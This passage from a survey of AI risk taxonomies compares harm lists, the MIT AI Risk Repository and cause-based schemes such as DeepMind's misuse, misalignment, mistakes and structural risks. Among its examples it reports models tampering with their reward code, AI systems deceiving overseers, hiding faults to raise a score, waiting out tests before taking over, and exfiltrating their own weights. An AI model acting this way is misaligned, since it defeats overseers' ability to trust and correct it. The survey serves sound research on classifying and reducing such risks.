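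The first and third areas show how a harm list and a failure list classify the same problems differently. A language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. If its training text is full of stereotypes or errors, a good predictor will repeat them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that even perfectly accurate training text would not solve the problem of errors, because a system that learns patterns of words can barely distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". An engineer could call both the stereotypes and the errors specification failures, since the model meets a training objective that leaves out fairness and truth. The harm list separates them because they hurt people in different ways, such as by demeaning a group or by leading someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

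Weidinger and colleagues also label each risk "observed" if it has already appeared in language models, or "anticipated" if it has not but seems likely enough to deserve attention. The paper's headings list only 20 risks, ten of each kind. All 21 appear in a longer version from the year before, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021).

All four risks in the first area are labelled observed, while nine of the twelve in the last three areas are labelled anticipated. This partly reflects what researchers could measure. They already had benchmarks for stereotypes, but had no good way to test a model's effect on wages. Some of the labels are also out of date now, as Weidinger and colleagues expected. Presenting a model's text as one's own exam answer was an anticipated risk in 2022, but teachers now deal with it routinely.

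The list deliberately covers the running of a model but not its training, so it omits the working conditions of people who label data. It also deliberately leaves out risks that depend on a particular application, except those of general-purpose chatbots. Models that combine text with images or robotics are excluded too, as is any danger that would require superintelligence. Weidinger and colleagues finished the longer version in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

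### Five kinds of harm from any algorithm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) covers more than language models. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks on search engines, hiring tools, image taggers and other systems, and sorts the harms found in them into five themes.

Representational harms occur when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, as when advertisers target housing adverts by race. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, such as a voice recogniser that makes more errors for certain speakers. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people and include online stalking. Social-system harms affect society as a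 whole, for instance by increasing inequality.

Shelby and colleagues did not sort harms by failure. They argue that a list of failures is useful to someone examining one technology, but often gives little help in foreseeing who or what that technology will hurt. They also see a problem with lists that cover only one kind of model, because a social network or search engine runs several kinds at once and the people who build such products need to think about all of them together.

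They acknowledge that a designer who works through their list may stop imagining harms that are not on it. They also acknowledge that they drew mainly on academic work with a Eurocentric outlook, so their list could easily leave out harms that community groups know about but scholars have not written up.

### A list made from rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* bases its taxonomy on 24 company and government policies. Its researchers, from the company Virtue AI, Stanford and several other universities, thought that existing taxonomies relied too much on academic literature and did not fully reflect what companies and governments restrict.

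Eight of the policies came from governments: five from China, two from the European Union and one from the United States. The other 16 came from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Most were acceptable-use policies, which list what customers must not do with a model.

The researchers read every line of each document and noted the risks it named. They then matched risks that the documents described in different words. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and mentioned law, medicine, finance and accounting. The researchers recorded law, medicine and finance as shared risks and accounting as one that only Google named. They did this by hand because a language model might have added risks that were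 not in the documents.

Finally, they grouped the specific risks into broader ones, and grouped those again, until they had four levels.

| First level | Second-level categories | Third-level categories | Fourth-level categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
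| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

### What 314 categories buy and cost

One branch of AIR 2024 begins with "Societal Risks", a category too broad to be very informative by itself. The second level narrows this to economic harm, and the third to the displacement or disempowerment of workers. The fourth level lists four specific risks: undermining workers' rights, worsening job quality, encouraging undue surveillance of workers, and causing harmful disruption to the labour force.

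All four come from one sentence in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. None of the company policies mentions them, and neither do the other seven government documents. Someone comparing policies only at the second level could easily miss this gap, because some companies have rules against other economic harms, such as fraudulent schemes. Depending on one rule can also make a category fragile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an updated list that used only rules in force would need another source for the whole branch.

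Fine divisions are useful in a different way for harassment, which every company in the study prohibits. The fourth level divides it into 11 risks, including threats, bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company names more than six of them. This is only moderate evidence that the companies disagree, since a firm that bans "harassment" presumably means to ban doxxing too. A user who wants to know exactly what the rule covers, or a tester who has to write prompts for it, would still need the longer list.

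The count of 314 makes the list look broader than it is. The researchers produced 60 of the entries by combining every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age, caste and pregnancy, and another 72 by combining privacy violations with types of sensitive data. These 132 entries make up 42% of the list. They are a useful reminder to test for discrimination by caste as well as by race, but many of them share the same remedy. Scoring a company by the number of entries it covered would also give a great deal of weight to privacy and discrimination, simply because the researchers expanded those two subjects in this way.

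### Where companies and governments differ

Taken together, the company policies name more kinds of risk than the government rules do. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* finds 23 of the 45 third-level categories in EU law and 23 in Chinese rules. For the US order, it gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven of the EU's 23. Many of the others appear in recitals, which explain a law's purpose but are not binding.

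Companies and governments also focus on different risks. Company policies concentrate on what a user might ask a model to produce. The researchers sorted the 16 company documents into 13 sets. All 13 address harassment and privacy violations, 12 address sexual content for money, and 12 address child sexual abuse. Governments look more at what organisations do with AI. The EU, the US and China all address unfair market practices, but among the companies only DeepSeek and Baidu do. All three governments also address systems that operate unsafely without human control, which only six of the 13 sets of company policies discuss in any detail.

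Some differences are political. DeepSeek and Baidu prohibit content that subverts state authority or damages state interests, as Chinese regulations require, and their policies cover more than 90% of the categories in China's rules on generative AI. DeepSeek's policies have the broadest coverage of any company's in the study. The researchers warn against treating that breadth as a virtue, because enforcing some of these prohibitions amounts to censorship. They also point out that a policy's coverage does not measure what a company does to make its models safe.

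The choice of documents matters as much as the method of reading them. The researchers left out policies they found too general, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. They also left out companies' frameworks for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. An acceptable-use policy sets rules for people's behaviour, so a list made from such policies will include a lot about misuse and little about models that pursue the wrong goal. The comparison also dates from mid-2024. OpenAI had already removed some of its detailed prohibitions that January, and other policies will have changed since.

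### The AI Risk Repository: a list made from lists

By 2024 there were enough taxonomies to justify a systematic search. Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, did one and published the results in a public database, the AI Risk Repository. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven collections of preprints for work that mentioned AI, a risk or harm, and a framework, taxonomy or review. After adding results from citation searches and suggestions from experts, they had 17,288 records.

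Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using a program that learns from their decisions and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They planned to stop once they had met several conditions, including a run of 50 irrelevant records. This method can leave a relevant paper so far down the queue that reviewers may stop before reaching it. As a check, the reviewers had chosen four key papers in advance, and the program had placed the last of them several thousand records further down. They switched to a different learning model, which put the paper among its first two suggestions. They screened 7,945 records in total and left 9,343 unread.

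The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and other researchers have since suggested 122 more, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74. The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from these documents, keeping the original wording.

The resulting 1,725 entries cover fewer than 1,725 different dangers, because many documents name the same ones. Some documents also supplied far more entries than others. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 documents supplied about 770 entries, or roughly 18 each, while nine documents that the team added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each. Percentages of entries therefore give more weight to the concerns of a few long taxonomies, a problem that percentages of documents avoid because each document counts once.

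### How the repository sorts its entries

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to place every item in an existing classification. They look for common themes among the items that don't fit, revise the categories, and repeat until every relevant item has a place.

For the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm, they started with the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues. Three groups of entries often didn't fit: failures and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and problems of competition or governance. They added a seventh domain for the first group and new subdomains for the others. This leading list of harms and the split into specification, robustness and assurance had each left out much of what the other was meant to cover. The list had no place for an AI system with the wrong goal, and the split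 has no place for fraud.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

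The domains overlap, and critics object that some name causes while others name effects. The team put an entry that fitted several domains in the one that seemed most relevant. Three people coded the entries, with one person responsible for each, and they tried to follow what the original authors had written without guessing what they meant. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

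The team adapted the Causal Taxonomy from earlier work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each entry by how the risk arises, using one answer to each of three questions.

| Question | Answers, with share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
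| Timing: when does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

"Deployment" here means the point when end users, not only developers, are using the system. "Other" covers entries that are unclear or fit more than one answer.

Suppose a campaign worker has a language model write fake news about an opponent. In the Domain Taxonomy, this falls under misuse, in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. In the Causal Taxonomy, it is a risk caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment. This is the most common of the 27 possible combinations and accounts for 18% of entries. The next most common, at 14%, is a risk caused by an AI, unintentionally, after deployment, which would describe a chatbot that mistakenly tells a patient to take the wrong dose.

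### What existing taxonomies cover

No document in the repository covers all 24 subdomains. The typical document covers eight, and the range is from one to 20. The three harm lists described above cover slightly more subdomains than average.

| Taxonomy | Subdomains covered, out of 24 | Domains with no entries |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | 13 | AI system safety |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | AI system safety, misinformation |
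| Shelby and colleagues | 10 | AI system safety |

Together, the three taxonomies cover 16 of the 24 subdomains. Six of the eight they miss make up the entire domain of AI system safety, which includes misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness. AIR 2024 has a gap under misinformation even though it has a category for deception, because the repository uses "misinformation" only for unintended falsehoods and puts deliberate ones under misuse.

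Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and loss of privacy in 56%. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in only 7%, or five documents. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment with two sets of driving models, one trained on American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles and the other on Indian ones. Both conventions are meant to clear a path, but when the two sets met, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Testing either set alone would not have revealed the problem. Two documents cover the welfare of AI systems themselves, in case some turn out to be sentient.

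A taxonomy with low coverage can still be useful. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues covers just one subdomain in the repository because it is entirely about multi-agent risks. A specialist in those risks would learn more from it than from a general list that gives them one line. The average of eight out of 24 subdomains mainly shows that readers can't rely on any one taxonomy to cover all the risks.

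The figures on timing count the risks that taxonomies describe, which may differ a good deal from what happens in the world. If ten authors copied a risk from an earlier list, its share would rise even though the danger had not changed. Decisions about scope also affect the figures. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out training, so the repository records no risks before deployment for their taxonomy.

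Slattery and colleagues accept that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect. They still suggest, reasonably, that heavy attention to deployed systems could hide dangers during development. But they go too far when they propose that regulators could use training requirements to address the share of risks caused by humans and technical standards to address the share caused by AI. A regulator deciding where to spend money would need to know how much damage each cause does, and the number of times a cause appears in published lists is a poor measure of that.

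### The case for a single shared list

Common terms would save a lot of work. The AIR 2024 researchers had to compare OpenAI's and Google's clauses line by line to discover that both companies were worried about chatbots acting as doctors and lawyers. A company that sells in Europe, America and China has to compare their laws in the same way. Slattery and colleagues note that the US and the EU, in their 2022 joint roadmap on AI, called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for their approaches to work together.

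A broad list also makes gaps visible. Someone reading the company policies one at a time would probably not notice that all of them omit job quality, but an empty row in a table makes the omission obvious. Researchers planning another general taxonomy can likewise use the repository to see that more than three quarters of existing ones already discuss socioeconomic harm, and that multi-agent risks would be a better use of their time.

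The list appeals to auditors and lawmakers because it can serve as a checklist. Its twenty-four subdomains are few enough to go through in a design meeting. A company could record what it had done about each one, and an auditor could check that record. Legislators who use words like "harm" could refer to the named categories, which would leave less to argue about in court.

A single list of harms also helps developers avoid reducing one harm at the expense of another. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of hate speech detectors, which wrongly flag a disproportionate amount of what marginalised groups write. A team concerned only with hate speech might count such a tool as a success, but having discrimination on the same list would give it a reason to check whose posts were being removed.

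Finally, the categories match what people suffer. A woman who is refused a mortgage knows what happened to her, but she can't tell whether the bank's model had a badly chosen objective, skewed training data or trouble with an unusual application, and she shouldn't have to find out before she complains. Categories of harm are also likely to last. Discrimination in lending is older than computers, so a category for it would still apply if AI worked completely differently, while "reward gaming" would mean little for a system that did not learn from rewards or pursue some other measurable score.

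This is a good reason to have a shared list, but a weaker reason to rely on it when assessing a particular product. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes the taxonomies of Weidinger and Shelby as invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for judging individual risks. False information from a language model may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing fiction. Both cases fall under the same entry on the list, so someone still has to work out how much that harm matters for the product being assessed.

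### Limits of the repository

The repository doesn't help with that judgement because it has no estimates of likelihood or severity. An entry about profanity counts the same as one about biological weapons. Slattery and colleagues say the field would benefit from such estimates and point to a forecasting tournament that produced some for catastrophic risks. They also did not record how risks affect one another, although the hate-speech example suggests that these interactions can matter a great deal.

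It is also unclear whether other people would sort the entries in the same way. In a trial, the two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records when deciding which papers to include, but Slattery and colleagues report no comparable figure for placing risks in domains. They have not tested the taxonomies on people outside the project, though they want future researchers to do so, and the test would be fairly cheap. Some choices would be hard. One auditor might file the earlier case of the leaked email address under loss of privacy, another under attacks on AI systems, and a third under fraud. The checklist would still be useful to each of them, but nobody could safely add up their results.

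The team excluded documents about a single sector, place, AI tool or category of risk, which kept the project manageable. They advise people who work in a field such as medical diagnostics to consider a specialised list as well. Readers can't use the repository to judge how well researchers have covered a narrow subject, because the search may have excluded the best work on it. The team also left out non-English documents, for lack of resources.

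The Causal Taxonomy simplifies in ways its team acknowledges. Many accidents come from a person and a machine acting together, as when a driver trusts a car that cannot detect a truck, and a choice between "human" and "AI" describes these badly. They can be classed as "Other", but that category also includes entries with no stated cause. The line between before and after deployment is blurred too, because developers now keep retraining and updating models already in use.

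## Sorting by cause: accidents, misuse and structural risks

A cause-based taxonomy sorts risks by who or what causes them and whether the cause is deliberate. Suppose a city loses its electricity, either because a hacker used AI to attack the grid or because the AI system running the grid overloaded a power line by mistake. The harm is the same, but the police can help only in the first case, and better maintenance records would help only in the second. People who sort by cause want to keep such cases apart.

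### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents an early scheme of this kind to explain how an AI system becomes dangerous. The scheme combines four causes with two stages, which gives eight pathways.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A saboteur alters the software during development | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause more |
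| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers run a program they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes one bit in the computer's memory |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Some of these are far-fetched, and Yampolskiy accepts that the cosmic ray is very unlikely. He mainly wanted to draw attention to the top row. Most safety research at the time dealt with poor design, but Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the most important problem, because somebody who wants a dangerous system can build in all the other faults too. Sceptics could also dismiss worries about poor design by saying that the predicted side effects might never appear, but that objection doesn't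 apply to a system that somebody built to do harm.

Yampolskiy admits that most problems fit several pathways, and that the two stages are hard to separate for a system that keeps rewriting itself. The "by mistake" pathway even includes a system that works exactly as its builders wanted but that another society considers malevolent. Slattery and colleagues still chose this scheme as the starting point for their Causal Taxonomy, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

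### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people usually divided AI risks into just two kinds, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a person using AI unethically, and an accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They wanted analysts to also look at the "structure" of a situation, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

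Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about the First World War. Historians still argue about this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country that can use AI to track its rival's missiles and submarines might be able to destroy them all in a first strike. Fearing this, the rival would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. AI would make war more likely even if none of the weapons used it.

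Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer may prevent an accident. A structural risk stays about the same, because everyone else is still under pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

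Structural factors can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the commercial pressure would have remained. Governments can change such incentives within a country through regulation and liability law, but no comparable authority exists between countries.

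### A decision tree for responsibility

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies by asking who is accountable. They borrow fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from an event they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with questions whose answers cover every case. Covering every case is easy, as they point out, but it does not make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting accidents by whether the day of the month was a prime number would cover every case.

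Their tree has five questions. A "no" ends the process and gives the type of risk, while a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A company leaks the artificial hate speech it had generated to test a filter |
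| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant makes a large part of the population anxious |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a harmful but profitable system despite complaints from its staff |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists use AI to carry out attacks |

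A "yes" to all five questions gives Type 6, state weaponisation, such as a government using AI to kill people in a war.

The email assistant shows how the tree works. In this fictional story, a company with over a billion users builds an assistant that suggests replies and explains them. The assistant learns from how often people send its suggestions, and people send more of them when it has made them nervous about offending someone. A single company is accountable and must have expected a large effect, but it did not foresee the harm, so the case is Type 3. If employees had noticed the harm and managers had ignored them, the same software would be a Type 4 case. Critch and Russell look mainly to research on making AI systems serve people's real interests to address Type 3, while for Type 4 they want outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand.

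Type 1 exists because the other types all assume a creator with intentions. Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's scheme for making that assumption throughout. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from various companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, and no single creator's intentions could explain it. Yampolskiy mentioned that individually safe systems might become dangerous as a group, but classified this under the machines' own behaviour.

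Two careful people could follow the tree and reach different types, because it is unclear whether someone who adapts a system counts as one of its creators. All the questions are about the creators, so a delivery drone that a criminal loads with explosives should be Type 2 or 3, because the company that made it meant no harm. Critch and Russell follow this reading when they put the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. But they discuss the drone under criminal weaponisation, which makes sense only if the criminal counts as a creator.

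### DeepMind's four areas

The most detailed scheme of this kind is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It covers only severe harm, defined as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, so a single self-driving car crash would not qualify.

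| Area | What happens | Main source of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | A system gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
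| Mistakes | The AI system does harm without knowing it | The world is complex | A system running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | People gradually hand political and economic control to AI systems |

The table groups together risks that similar measures could reduce. Intent matters because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI system. Mistakes differ from structural risks partly because they come from a short sequence of outputs, whereas structural harms develop slowly enough for people to respond. DeepMind's researchers also say that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented a structural harm. This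 is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, and Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

The paper explicitly says that its four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and may not cover everything. The names also vary, as *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's announcement of the paper, calls the third area "accidents".

### When an AI system "knows"

The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the AI system knew. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse, meaning reasons that researchers could in principle find in the system or its training. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral and nobody told it about the funeral.

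In the announcement's example of misalignment, a person asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. If the cinema's website had wrongly listed those seats as free, booking them would have been a mistake rather than misalignment.

The system doesn't have to be able to state its reason. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned on this definition if the applicant's group detectably affects its internal calculations. So is a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. The category therefore covers much more than AIs that plot against people, and the researchers acknowledge that they are using a very broad idea of knowledge.

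### Why the plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. They recommend releasing systems in stages, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, and using "shields" that check each action before the system takes it. Defences that can withstand a determined attacker should usually withstand an honest error too. They think a mistake could still cause severe harm if an AI system doing scientific research invented a dangerous technology without realising it, or if armed forces deployed unreliable systems for fear of falling behind. The second example weakens the case for leaving out both mistakes and structural risks, because military competition is a structural cause.

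Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI company can't create. They still take these risks seriously, and describe governance as at least as important as technical work.

For misuse, the plan starts with tests of whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, the developer trains it to refuse such requests, monitors how people use it, and may limit it to approved users. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could often remove the safeguards.

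The plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a system with the right goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't assess alone. Because this may have failed, the developer then limits the system's access and supervises it closely, as it would an employee who might be a saboteur.

The scheme is still in use. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar call the 2025 paper the best place to read about their team's overall vision. They also report that DeepMind was the first company to add a section on misalignment to its framework for managing severe risks.

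### Where specification, robustness and assurance fit

DeepMind's three-way split of 2018 can be mapped onto the newer areas, but only specification stays mostly in one piece.

| Class in 2018 | Place among the areas of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Specification | Mostly misalignment |
| Robustness to deliberate attack | Misuse, if a user gets around the safeguards to do harm |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Misalignment if the system pursues a wrong goal, a mistake if it lacks information or ability |
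| Assurance | No area of its own, because it is a kind of safeguard and can help with several causes |

Under the newer scheme, it matters less whether goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal from a correct reward) is a failure of specification or of robustness. Shah and colleagues treat it and faulty specifications as the two sources of misalignment. One experiment involved both. Researchers trained models in settings where the models could exploit small flaws in the specification, for instance by telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward.

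Other robustness failures are still hard to classify. When researchers moved the bridge, the agents ran into lava because what they had learned no longer worked, which sounds like an intrinsic reason. But it is a stretch to say that they ran into the lava "knowingly", and most engineers would call it a mistake.

Compared with specification, robustness and assurance, sorting by cause mainly adds the role of people. Using AI to defraud pensioners by email now clearly counts as misuse, and structural risks include harms from systems that work as intended.

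The four areas still leave a gap when the developer intends harm. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so a government that builds an AI system to spy on its citizens, and gets what it wanted, fits neither. They list unprecedented surveillance among the structural risks, but that category also fits poorly if one ruler could end the programme by changing course. Cases like this worried Yampolskiy most, and Critch and Russell have a type for them. The omission is understandable in a company's plan for its own models, but a regulator who adopted the four areas would need to fill the gap.

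### Matching the cause to the remedy

The best argument for sorting by cause is that it shows who has to act and with what tools. The power cut described at the start of this section could have at least four causes.

| Why the power failed | Area | Who has to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker used AI to find a weakness in the grid's software | Misuse | The AI developer, the grid operator and the police | Restrict access, repair the software, arrest the hacker |
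| The AI running the grid hid faults because reporting them lowered its score | Misalignment | Alignment researchers | Improve oversight during training, limit what the system can do alone |
| The AI did not know that a line needed maintenance | Mistake | The grid operator's engineers | Keep better records, test more, add a check on each action |
| Competing suppliers all used AI to cut spare capacity and keep prices low | Structural risk | A regulator or legislature | Require every supplier to keep a minimum reserve |

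The example in the last row meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test because a single supplier that kept more spare capacity would probably lose customers, and the grid would still be short of power.

The cause also affects how to test a safeguard. An operator can estimate how often a line will fail from many ordinary trials, but those trials are a poor guide to what a hacker will do, because the hacker will look for cases the trials missed. Shah and colleagues therefore want teams of testers to attack the safeguards against misuse, with advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. For misalignment, the testers can alter the model so that it tries to do harm, then see whether the other defences stop it.

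*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also pairs intentional risks with measures such as checking customers' identities, and unintentional risks with measures such as investigating why incidents happened. *Astra* (2026) sorts directly by remedy, counting something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. This excludes a failure caused by the destruction of a building. The word "conceivably" makes the test very broad, since a new version that refused more requests could reduce almost any misuse.

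Sorting risks by blame is a less reliable guide to action than sorting them by cause. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi says DeepMind's four risk areas are sorted by who is at fault, and warns that this is not an ideal way to find the best course of action. A burglar is to blame for a burglary, for example, but the householder can help prevent it by fitting a better lock. DeepMind's plan avoids this problem in the case of misuse, where it gives most of the work to the developer even though the user is at fault.

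### Reading intent

A student and a criminal can type the same question about how a computer virus works and get the same answer, so a record of the conversation may not show whether it was misuse. An AI system's intentions are at least as hard to establish. Shah and Farquhar describe "model forensics", in which researchers investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether malign intent caused it. In one case a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but ambiguous instructions turned out to explain the behaviour, so classifying the incident by how it looked would have given the wrong cause.

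This is a serious problem for sorting incidents but a smaller one for preventing them. A developer can restrict a dangerous capability to approved users without knowing what any particular person intends, although some honest users will lose access.

Intent also comes in degrees. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger expects the typical disaster to involve neither, and to come from people who accept an obvious risk to others because they stand to gain a lot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which separates misuse, misalignment and accidents much as DeepMind does, illustrates the problem. It defines accidents as happening despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices, but also blames them on a culture of moving fast and breaking things. Under that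 definition, harm caused by a developer who skipped reasonable tests would not be an accident.

Several people defended the old terms in the comments on Krueger's post. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also found the distinction useful because newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe must be deliberate. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

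Both sides have a point, but the law's terms are better than either side's. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, lists five legal grades of culpability: intent, a side effect the person knew about, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. Critch and Russell's "wilful indifference" covers some of the cases between intent and pure accident, which DeepMind's four areas leave out.

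### Several causes at once

Many cases belong in more than one area. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They suggest using the defences against both. This is sensible advice for planning, because a company can combine safeguards, but it is less helpful to somebody who has to record a single cause in a database.

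Ordinary cases can have causes that are just as mixed. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives an example in which researchers release a language model because publishing it will help their reputations, and someone then uses it to spread misinformation. The person spreading it misuses the model, but the incentive to publish is a structural cause. Labelling the case only as misuse describes just the last step, which is the error Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained about.

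thezvi adds the case of a user who honestly asks for the wrong thing and gets it. The user meant no harm and the AI did what the user wanted, so the error is human. DeepMind's "mistakes" could perhaps be stretched to include it, and thezvi suggests doing so explicitly.

### What counts as structural

"Structural" can easily become a catch-all category. DeepMind's examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, growing inequality, the possibility that AI systems are conscious, and military attacks that a country can deny. No single measure would help with all of these, so the category breaks the paper's own rule of grouping risks by remedy. Some of these risks are also probably not structural. If a company mistreated a conscious AI system, for example, it could end the mistreatment by changing its own behaviour.

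*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* proposes treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a category of risk. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense, but one can still ask how far incentives contributed to a particular crash. This is probably the most accurate use of the term, though it is inconvenient for anyone who wants a list with a separate heading for each risk.

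Those who keep the category can divide it. The same post separates AI risks that have structural causes, such as competition that leads engineers to disable a brake, from other risks that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) examines the first group in more detail, using research on past disasters to classify the organisational failings that contributed to them. These divisions matter because different structural problems need different remedies. A company's poor safety culture can count as structural because it may survive the departure of any one manager, but the company can still reform itself. Two countries in an arms race would probably need a treaty to end it.

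## Why critics want taxonomies for particular kinds of model

Most taxonomies of failures, harms and causes cover AI in general or language models. Some researchers think these taxonomies are too broad to guide anyone who works on another kind of system. For example, a company about to release a voice-cloning tool can't learn from the entry "malicious use" in a general list who is likely to misuse the tool, whom they will hurt, or what to change before the release.

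Readers often can't tell which kind of AI a list covers. Slattery and colleagues found that 27 of the 74 documents in their repository don't define the type of AI they mean. Another 13 cover large language models, ten generative AI, eight general-purpose AI, four artificial general intelligence and three machine learning. The remaining nine use other terms, such as "AI assistant" or "embodied AI". The repository excludes documents about a single tool. Someone who consults a general list while building a speech generator will often have to guess which entries apply.

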